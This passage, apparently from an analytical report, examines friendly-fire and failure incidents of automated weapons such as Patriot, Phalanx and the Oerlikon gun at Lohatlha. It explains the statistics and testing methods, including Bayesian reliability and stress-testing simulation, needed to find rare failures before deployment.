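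In December 2004, Central Command published a summary of the military investigation into the shootdown of the Navy jet. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not explain either finding. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that its release took more than 20 months because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings.

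This leaves unclear the state of the jet's IFF and the batteries' communications, and how long the crews had to decide. The control mode is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes an operator firing both missiles after receiving approval, but it wrongly calls Patriot a Navy system, so it is a weak source. But the violation of launch procedures suggests that people took part in the decision. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, the military banned fully automatic mode in response to the friendly-fire incidents.

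The leading explanation for the mistake is a false track. Hawley blamed electromagnetic interference in a 2017 account. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had studied Patriot since the Gulf War, suggested to MIT Technology Review how this could happen. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its signal takes to return. If it picks up a signal from a neighbouring battery's radar, it may calculate a position for an object that isn't there. The software may then match this false target with a real aircraft nearby, so that the aircraft appears to the crew as a missile.

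Some evidence supports Postol's explanation. An Army document quoted by CBS News described "spurious TBMs" (tactical ballistic missiles) at Patriot sites across the theatre. Riggs recalled a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, bursting into a command post and shouting at the crew not to shoot. Postol also pointed out that two of the interceptors fired at friendly jets had turned sharply to reach them, as if launched at something else. But he was working from outside the investigation, and his explanation is plausible rather than established.

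If interference was the cause, the same signals could have misled both batteries, so their agreement was weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed.

The pre-war tests had predicted that Patriot might engage a friendly jet, but it is much less clear whether they had predicted false tracks from crowded radars. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together and had not trained for it. A large joint test might have revealed the problem, but the Director complained in DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* that the services' test ranges were too limited for consistent and effective joint testing. He was writing about weapons in general, so his complaint offers an explanation for the gap but did not predict the shootdown. The published record gave no rate for false tracks and did not identify the circumstances in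 which they would lead to a launch.

By 2 April, however, commanders had better evidence than any test had given them, because eleven days earlier Patriot had classified a friendly jet as a missile and a crew had shot it down. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in 1991, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the Army should have stood the system down until it understood why. The evidence from the war was enough to predict that another such mistake might happen, though not where or when.

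Sources disagree on some basic facts. The table includes figures from a U.S. Army statement (2004) and from a user-edited crash listing, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*.

| Question | What the sources give | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| When did the Tornado crash? | Ministry of Defence: 23:48 on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Government Executive: 24 March | Time zones explain 22 and 23 March; 24 March is probably an error |
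| When did the F-16 fire? | CBS News: 25 March, but also nine days before 2 April, which would be 24 March | Possibly time zones |
| When did the F/A-18 crash? | Most sources: 2 April. Aviation Safety Network: 00:45 local time on 3 April | Time zones |
| How many engagements did Patriot have? | Hawley: 11 by US units, two of them against friendly jets. CBS News: 12, three of them against friendly jets | CBS News probably counted the F-16, at which Patriot did not fire |
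| How many batteries took part? | Defense Science Board: up to 40 American and 22 allied. U.S. Army: 41 American and 13 allied | Unclear |

By Hawley's count, 18 per cent of engagements were against friendly jets. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the same two shootdowns also amount to about one per 20,000 flights. Comparing either rate with the 30 per cent from the early 1990s requires knowing what that was a percentage of.

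### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board set up a task force on Patriot in August 2003. Its full report is classified, but the summary of January 2005 names three shortfalls.

One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). The 2003 task force remained puzzled that Mode 4's known weakness "never garners enough resolve and support" for a proper fix. Part of the reason is that the Board's own 1996 report had accepted a delay in major improvements. Robert Everett, who chaired the 1996 study, was also a member of the 2003 task force. The 2003 task force recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

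Another shortfall was that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's AWACS radar planes could not reliably exchange tracks and recognise when two tracks referred to the same aircraft. Coyle had described much the same problem in 1995.

The remaining shortfall was the way the Army operated Patriot. Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war, by the Defense Science Board's count, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The board's task force wanted operators to have more control. Tests of the equipment alone would not have exposed the mismatch between Patriot's setup and the kind of war being fought, but the coalition could reasonably have expected to dominate the air, as it had in 1991.

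A Raytheon spokesman told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. That is true of IFF and shared awareness, but the overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were in Patriot's own software.

The task force also warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the incidents. The three shortfalls it identified are therefore better read as weaknesses of the whole air defence system than as proven causes of each incident. The British inquiry found signs of all three in the Tornado's loss. For the F/A-18, the public evidence does not show whether IFF played any part.

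In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force called the missile defence a substantial success, judging eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The U.S. Army claimed nine out of nine. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. They were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but their short range still made them fairly demanding targets.

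Stricter firing rules might have put this success at risk. The Defense Science Board argued in 1996 that the rules that minimise friendly fire usually do not minimise total casualties. This argument is somewhat persuasive in the case of the F/A-18, which the batteries mistook for a ballistic missile.

This argument is much weaker for the Tornado. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war and was to engage anti-radiation missiles only in self-defence. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, so the Army could have limited the anti-radiation missile criteria to weapons that Iraq was known to have, as the British inquiry wanted, without losing any of those successes.

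## How many trials it takes to find a rare failure

A cheap tracking exercise would probably have revealed the fault behind the Tornado's loss, but only if someone had thought to test the dangerous combination of conditions. Otherwise testers have to fly many passes and hope the failure turns up, and the rarer it is, the more passes they need.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a battery wrongly engages a friendly aircraft with probability p on each pass. It gets n passes in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run without mistakes is unlikely. The usual convention is to look for the p at which such a run has only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

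(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 passes produce no mistake, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. This limit is 3 divided by the number of passes. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note for medical researchers who look for side effects in small trials, extends the rule to other levels of confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so testers need about 460 passes without a mistake to show the same limit.

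Live-fire tests are much smaller than this. In 2017 the Army fired Patriot interceptors at five targets and hit them all, according to DOT&E. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but the full equation gives a p of 45 per cent, which means that a Patriot that missed 45 per cent of such targets would still have had a 5 per cent chance of hitting all five. Only one of the five was a cruise missile, so the test gives even less evidence about cruise missiles.

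The rule assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that a mistake on one pass does not make a mistake on the next more likely. Aircraft passes are often not independent. The four F-16s that a Patriot would have shot down in an exercise were flying in formation, so they probably represent one misjudgement rather than four. If 400 passes consist of 100 formations of four, the bound rises from 0.75 to 3 per cent.

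Mistakes cluster in combat too. Jennings (2026), in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject*, reported that three American jets were lost in a single incident. Counting them as three independent failures would overstate the amount of data. Later reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, so the case is not evidence about automated systems.

The rule also assumes that the test conditions resemble those in which the system will be used. If testers fly only level passes, they learn the failure rate only for level passes.

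### The rates of 2003

Two shootdowns in about 41,000 coalition flights is a rate of 1 in 20,500. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than that, testers would have needed some 61,000 flights without a failure, half as many again as the coalition flew in the war. An exercise with 500 passes would have had little chance of revealing the problem:

1 − (1 − 1/20,500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2.4 per cent

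The services' annual identification exercise could not have provided enough passes. In 2000 it lasted 12 days and involved about 3,500 people, and the programme cost $13.9 million that year, according to the U.S. Navy's *FY 2002 RDT&E,N Budget Item Justification* (2001). If each exercise provided 500 passes, the services would have needed 123 exercises, at a total cost of about $1.7 billion.

In 2003, two of the 11 US Patriot engagements (18 per cent) were against friendly jets. Hawley called this rate unacceptable in a report for the Army Research Laboratory.

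With only 11 engagements, the underlying rate could be much lower or higher than 18 per cent. The exact 95 per cent interval runs between two values of p. At the lower one, two or more mistakes in 11 would have a chance of only 2.5 per cent:

1 − (1 − p)¹¹ − 11p(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 2 per cent

At the upper one, two or fewer mistakes would have that chance:

(1 − p)¹¹ + 11p(1 − p)¹⁰ + 55p²(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 52 per cent

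The table applies the same method to the number of flights and to the Defense Science Board's millions of possible sightings. Multiplying flights by fire units gives about 2.5 million sightings. This figure is too high because it assumes that every unit could see every flight.

| Two wrong engagements out of | Rate | 95 per cent interval | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US units | 18 per cent | 2 to 52 per cent | When Patriot fires, how likely is the target to be friendly? |
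| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 169,000 to 1 in 5,700 | How likely is a friendly flight to end in a Patriot shootdown? |
| About 2.5 million possible sightings | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 | How often does a battery shoot down a friendly aircraft that it could see? |

Friendly jets' share of engagements depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, all else equal, friendly jets would have made up 2 of 92 engagements, or about 2 per cent. If Iraq had fired none, friendly jets would have made up every engagement. Pilots would have faced the same danger in each case. An officer deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation needs the share of engagements, but has to recalculate it for each war. The rate per flight is more useful for planning air operations, though it also changes with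 the number of batteries and the flight routes.

### Why exercises produced more mistakes than combat

If Patriot shot down only one friendly flight in 20,500, it seems odd that it targeted friendly aircraft in one exercise after another. Most of the puzzle disappears once flights are divided by condition:

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of flights in that condition × failure rate in that condition)

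The figures below are invented, but they show how large the effect can be.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of wartime flights | Share of exercise passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder answers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.92 per cent | 60 per cent |
| No answer, level flight | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| No answer, descending towards a battery | 1 in 20 | 0.08 per cent | 20 per cent |
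| **All flights** | | **about 1 in 20,000** | **about 1 in 100** |

With the same software, a war of 41,000 flights would produce about two mistakes and an exercise of 500 passes about five, so the exercise would almost certainly reveal the problem. The 2.4 per cent chance calculated earlier applies only if the exercise has the same mix of flying as the war.

There is good evidence that real exercises were harder than the 2003 war. Stone wrote that the 1995 exercise offered "very likely opportunities for fratricide". The opposing side flew F-16s and F-111s, both American types, and the batteries had to distinguish them from friendly fighters. In Iraq, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft.

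Radio queries may have made the difference larger. According to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained after the war, earlier exercises and tests had shown that too few aircraft were positively identified, partly because queries from so many radars overloaded the aircraft's transponders. This will happen more often when an exercise has more radars in a small area.

The Navy's budget document, however, describes the scenario for 2000 as closely mirroring real joint combat. Both descriptions can be right, because organisers can copy each event of a war accurately and still fit a month's worth of dangerous encounters into 12 days.

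Part of the gap also arises because the exercise reports include simulated shots and unidentified aircraft, while the combat rate includes only shootdowns. The combat rate leaves out the F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar, although Patriot had misidentified that jet too. The public record does not show how many other aircraft Patriot misidentified in 2003 without firing.

An exercise that is harder than war can still help to predict the wartime failure rate if the organisers record the conditions of each pass. The organisers of a 2000 exercise recorded much of this. It was probably the March evaluation in which, as the Arms Control Association reported, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice. Instruments tracked the position and weapon engagements of everyone who moved on the battlefield, and analysts studied the identification data behind each decision to fire. The organisers could therefore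 have estimated a failure rate for each condition, and war planners could have combined those rates with the flying they expected over Iraq. However, only the number of mistakes was made public.

### Failure rates too low to test

A failure rate of 1 in 20,500 flights is too high for a war with 41,000 flights. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through a similar war without shooting down a friendly aircraft, the Army would need a rate of about 1 in 390,000. Demonstrating that rate would take nearly 1.2 million flights without a failure.

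Two papers published in 1993 made the general case that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the computer would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers with a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they should still expect to wait 114 years.

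Testers can also fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

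*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure increased by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time increased by a factor of almost 12. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and are hard to find.

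They also calculated what a long run without failures is worth to someone with no other information. If a system has worked for a time t₀, the probability that it will work for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 61,000 flights without a failure, the chance of getting through another 41,000 would be only about 60 per cent.

Patriot is a less extreme case than an airliner's flight computer. If all 60 fire units ran throughout the 30 days of the war, they operated for 43,200 hours, with one shootdown per 21,600 hours. Butler and Finelli would call that "moderate reliability", well within the range that testing can measure. Demonstrating that rate would take about 65,000 hours without a failure, which 60 units could provide in 45 days. An army could collect that many hours in peacetime with its launchers switched off, but the harder problem is that peacetime flying would contain few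 of the dangerous conditions.

Other researchers have cautioned against treating the argument as a universal limit. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people are willing to pay for.

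In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggested instead arranging the surroundings so that the software does not need to be so reliable. For Patriot, this could mean safe corridors in which batteries hold fire.

### Using earlier evidence

Testers rarely start with no information. They may have data on an earlier version, or know that the manufacturer's previous upgrades worked well. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine this with new results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, two numbers, a and b, describe what an observer believes beforehand. After a further t₀ flights without a failure, the probability of getting through another t flights is

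((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Someone with no prior information can use a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the simpler formula above. Each earlier failure adds 1 to a, and each earlier flight adds 1 to b. The expected failure rate is a divided by b, where b includes the new flights.

If engineers start from the 2003 record, a is 3 and b is 41,000, and the expected rate is about 1 in 13,700. Suppose the Army then changes the software and flies 500 passes without a mistake. If the old record still applies in full, the estimate falls only slightly, to 1 in 13,800. If engineers treat the changed software as a new product and ignore the old record, the estimate is 1 in 500. It would be absurd to conclude that the repair made Patriot 27 times as dangerous, but engineers cannot tell from the old record whether the repair worked. The estimate depends mostly on how far they trust the repair, and the 500 passes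 provide little evidence to settle that. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to become confident that it had not except to run the software for a long time.

A manufacturer's good record gives only limited assurance that its next product will meet the requirement. If all n earlier products met it and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful upgrades, the probability that the sixth will succeed is 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

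Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the rate at which they fail together only if the failures are independent. If the software misclassifies one jet in 1,000 and one transponder in 100 fails, independent failures would coincide once in 100,000 flights. In the Tornado's case the failures were linked, because the software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one of the signs of a missile. Butler and Finelli described an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

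Bayesian methods are more useful for giving warnings. If a battery made one mistaken engagement in 500 independent passes, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval would be about 1 in 20,000, close to the rate seen in 2003. If it made no mistakes in an exercise of the same size, testers still could not rule out a rate more than a hundred times higher than that. The mistakes that Patriot made in exercises before the war therefore deserved more weight than any test of similar size without mistakes, even though the exercises exaggerated how often such mistakes would happen in combat.

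### Simulations that search for failures

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. If each friendly flight takes a minute to simulate, one simulator running in real time could complete 61,000 flights in 43 days. For much rarer failures, engineers can use methods that concentrate on the dangerous cases.

Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to control the disturbances in a simulation, which for an air defence system might be a pilot's manoeuvres, radar noise and missing radio replies. The algorithm earns a reward for bringing the system closer to failure and a larger one for doing so with disturbances that are likely to happen. Over many runs it learns which combinations are both plausible and dangerous. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, used this method on a prototype that warns pilots of other aircraft.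 It found near-collisions much more effectively than random simulation, and the ones it found were more likely to occur in practice. Engineers can use such results to identify the circumstances of a failure but not its overall rate.

Importance sampling can estimate the rate. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for this in the calculation. In the invented example above, jets with no transponder reply descend towards a battery on 0.08 per cent of wartime flights. Suppose engineers make this half of their simulated flights. Each failure in those flights then counts as 0.08/50 = 0.0016 of a failure. In 4,000 runs there would be 2,000 such descents and about 100 failures, which give a rate of

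100 × 0.0016 / 4,000 = 1 in 25,000

for this condition. Ordinary random simulation would need about 2.5 million runs to produce as many failures of this kind.

More recent work has automated the choice of what to simulate. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments around a self-driving car. This let them evaluate the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving. Roads are an easier case, though, because researchers have a lot of data on how people normally drive, while air forces have far less on how pilots will fly in the next war. If the wartime share of those descents were 0.8 per cent instead of 0.08 per cent, the estimate of 1 in 25,000 would be ten times too low, however many runs the engineers made.

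The simulator itself may also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but thought this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the method of judging whether an output is correct. Judging is easy for friendly fire because the simulator's operators know which aircraft are friendly. Reproducing the radar echoes and radio replies is much harder. The Navy can check some of its simulations against tests in which an unmanned ship fires real weapons at incoming missiles, and DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2013 report that the simulations had failed to reproduce many of those tests.

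## Failures under conditions that were not tested

Every test, live or simulated, covers only the conditions its planners chose. A system's operational envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers have designed it to work or shown that it does. In practice, the envelope is a list of variables with a range for each. For an air defence system, the list would include how long the system has been running, how fast its targets fly, how much other air traffic there is, and how much clutter the radar picks up (unwanted echoes from hills, waves, rain or decoys). It would also include jamming and the positions of nearby friendly units.

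Each variable has three ranges. The designed range is set in the specification, the tested range is what testers have tried, and the used range is what troops encounter when they operate the system. For Patriot in 2003, the designed and used ranges differed because its software was suited to heavy missile attacks, but troops operated it among friendly aircraft.

When testers leave out a condition within the system's designed range, they have skipped part of the specification. Tests that cover that whole range can still miss conditions outside it, so somebody has to notice when troops start using the weapon differently, which nobody did in time in the 1991 Gulf War.

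### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile, hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced the failure to the way Patriot's computer handled time.

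The Army originally designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2, or about 670 metres per second. A battery would run for only a few hours in one place, then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds, whose speed GAO put at about Mach 5, or 1,680 metres per second. The battery guarding the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

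After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next look. It then processes echoes only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and goes on tracking it. The prediction is essentially

next position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. To convert the count into seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100…), just as a third is in decimals. Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the computer cut off the rest. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that this made the stored value too small by about one part in a million:

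stored tenth of a second = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046 seconds

time lost per hour = 3,600 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0034 seconds

The lost time grows for as long as the clock runs. The range gate shifts by the lost time multiplied by the target's speed.

| Hours running | Time lost (seconds) | Shift at 2,000 m/s | Shift at 1,680 m/s | Shift at 670 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 6 m | 2 m |
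| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m | 18 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m | 46 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 577 m | 230 m |

The distances at 2,000 metres per second come from GAO. They imply a higher missile speed than the 1,680 metres per second that GAO gave for the Scud elsewhere in the same report. The last column is for an aircraft flying at the speed Patriot was originally designed to handle.

Data from Israel showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. Army officials told GAO that the system would fail to track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which would happen after about 20 hours. If 20 per cent corresponds to 55 metres, the gate was about 275 metres wide, and after 100 hours its centre was two and a half times that width from the missile.

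Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the error almost cancels if both pulse times are wrong by the same fraction. With pulses one second apart, the computer would misplace a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second by only 2 millimetres.

According to Skeel, the error stopped cancelling when programmers added a routine during the Gulf deployment that converted clock time more accurately, to help with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. Skeel did not name his source for this, but his account fits GAO's figures and explains why such a small error had such a large effect.

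### The warning from Israel

The Army had evidence of the drift two weeks before the attack. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against external recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use external recorders, and the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which managed the software changes, received their data on 11 February.

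The office released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The battery at Dhahran must have begun its run by about 21 February. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, and officials blamed the delay on wartime transport.

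GAO found that officials had not used the Israeli data to work out when the system would become useless against a Scud. The calculation takes one line:

8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours

Before the attack, the Army had predicted the type of failure and had most of the information it needed to predict the circumstances in which it would occur. It lacked only one fact, how long its own batteries were running, which it could have learned by asking their crews.

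A working clock might not have saved the soldiers, because the battery would still have had to destroy the Scud. Skeel mentioned serious doubts that Patriot could do that.

### What a longer test would have shown

GAO mentioned one endurance test, which the Army ran after the attack. Whether an earlier one would have revealed the fault depends on what else the testers had varied. The shift is

shift in metres ≈ 0.0034 × hours running × target speed in metres per second

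The system loses the target when the gate is off by about 137 metres, half its width. Suppose testers had run the software used at Dhahran through the three tests below, and the gate was equally wide for all targets.

| Test | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, then an aircraft at 670 m/s | 55 m | Keeps the target |
| 1 hour, then a Scud at 2,000 m/s | 7 m | Keeps the target |
| 24 hours, then a Scud at 2,000 m/s | 165 m | Loses the target |

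After the first two tests, an army would know that Patriot could run for 24 hours and that it could track Scuds, but would not know that it was unable to do both together.

A shorter test could have been enough if testers had recorded more than successes and failures. After 8 hours, the system would still have tracked a Scud and passed the test, but recordings of the missile's position within the gate would have shown the drift, as the Israeli recordings did.

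If Skeel is right, an endurance test before the war would probably have found nothing, because the original software made the same error in both time values. The software became dangerous only after programmers applied their improvement in some places and missed others. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each version needed its own endurance test. The Army had a software test facility in Huntsville, where GAO staff later intercepted simulated Scuds. A 24-hour test there would have taken far less time than the ten days needed to get the correction to Dhahran.

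### Phalanx and the ships around it

In three accidents with the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the danger came from friendly ships or aircraft close to the line of fire. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reports that Phalanx can fire two seconds after it detects a target. That is too little time for a sailor to check what is beside or behind the target, so the crew has to consider this before switching the gun to automatic.

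On 11 October 1989 two US Navy ships, the El Paso and the Iwo Jima, held what the Navy called a routine gunnery exercise in the Atlantic, about 80 miles from Norfolk, Virginia. Objects fired from the El Paso's Phalanx gun hit two sailors on the Iwo Jima and killed one, the ship's navigator. In its first account, the Navy did not give the gun's control mode or explain why the sailors were hit. Whether anyone had tested the gun with another ship in that position is also unclear. The case is therefore good evidence that live fire near another ship is dangerous, but it provides almost no information about how the gun chose its target.

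On 25 February 1991, the day of the Scud attack on Dhahran, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that misleads radar-guided missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, according to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. A former officer of the Missouri estimated that four rounds hit his ship. Three bounced off, one went through a guest cabin, and nobody was hurt.

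Accounts differ on why the chaff was released. The US Department of Defense placed the burst during an attack by a Silkworm, an Iraqi anti-ship missile that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. In this version, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a missile. The Missouri released its chaff in response, and the cloud fell between the two American ships. If so, there was no missile, and the mistaken warning led to the burst.

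The Department of Defense wrote that the gun "malfunctioned", but gave no reason. The gun may have had a fault, or its software may have correctly applied criteria that a chaff cloud met. A repair would have fixed a fault in the gun, but a problem with the criteria would have affected every ship with the same software. Neither account mentions an earlier test with chaff from another ship. Testers could have run such a test safely with an unloaded gun, since they only needed to see whether it locked on.

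In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6E bomber that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific. Both of the bomber's crew members ejected and survived. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the organisers wanted to test how fast the ship would respond. The ship's crew had to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and open fire.

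American officials said the cable held the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres per second, so the target followed it by about 23 seconds on the American figure and about half a second on the Japanese one. The American figure is more plausible, because half a second would have left the crew no time to tell the jet from the target.

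Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical fault and said the gun's programming should have stopped it from hitting the plane. The investigation instead blamed human error. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice. Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reported that Japan's naval chief also ruled out mechanical failure. The reported findings don't give the gun's control mode or explain why its programming did not protect the plane.

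The same type of failure had happened in much the same circumstances less than two years before the Yuugiri's mistake. In September 1994 a Taiwanese frigate's Phalanx shot down a Learjet that was working as a target tug in an exercise, killing all four people on board. Investigators blamed human error in that case too. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that help crews see what the gun is aiming at.

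### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at Lohatlha, a South African army training centre. The next day, *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reported that the "computerised" gun had swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until it was empty.

South Africa's defence minister gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He said eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at targets on the ground. The crews had set them to manual, aiming each gun and then clamping its barrel in position. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others continued firing. When its crew fired again, the gun swung to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line.

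Even the official numbers are uncertain. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. One barrel would then have fired at least 120 shots a second, more than twice the rate of the Yuugiri's Phalanx, so the duration is probably wrong. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported eight shells in two seconds.

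If the crew had set the gun to manual, the accident would show that a change of mode can remove a safeguard. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within limits that the crew has set beforehand. In manual mode, only the clamp restrained the gun, so nothing kept the barrels within those limits once the gun broke loose. The accident would not be evidence about automatic engagement, because no computer was choosing targets.

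A board of inquiry led by a retired general found a mechanical cause. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that a connection between the hand-drive lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reported that the police likewise found neither negligence nor a software fault.

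Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for South Africa's air defence artillery, disputed this. Before the board reported, he told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials in the mid-1990s. Testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to keep the gun from swinging, and it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of these guns, and he suspected the software.

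After the board's findings, Young told Engelbrecht that the gun had apparently lacked end-stops, which limit how far it can turn, and that this was negligent. This is compatible with what the board found, because a broken pin could have started the gun swinging and the lack of end-stops could have let it continue.

His account of the trials is harder to assess because it is one man's recollection, and the gun he saw may have failed for another reason, under a different form of control. If he remembered correctly, testers had seen this type of failure more than ten years before the accident. Lekota promised to publish the investigation's results, but a later minister confirmed only that the report was complete, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

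Two days before the accident, the eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds each without trouble. That makes at least 4,000 rounds, but a sheared pin may do no harm until something else puts a load on it. Looking at the pins would have worked better. If the 10 pins had already sheared, inspecting eight of the 48 guns at random would have had an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of them:

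1 − (38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46 × … × 31/41) ≈ 0.87

The board recommended inspections, a redesign and a new operational test before the army accepted the guns again.

### Which conditions a test plan could have listed

| Case | Control mode | Unusual condition | Earlier test or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
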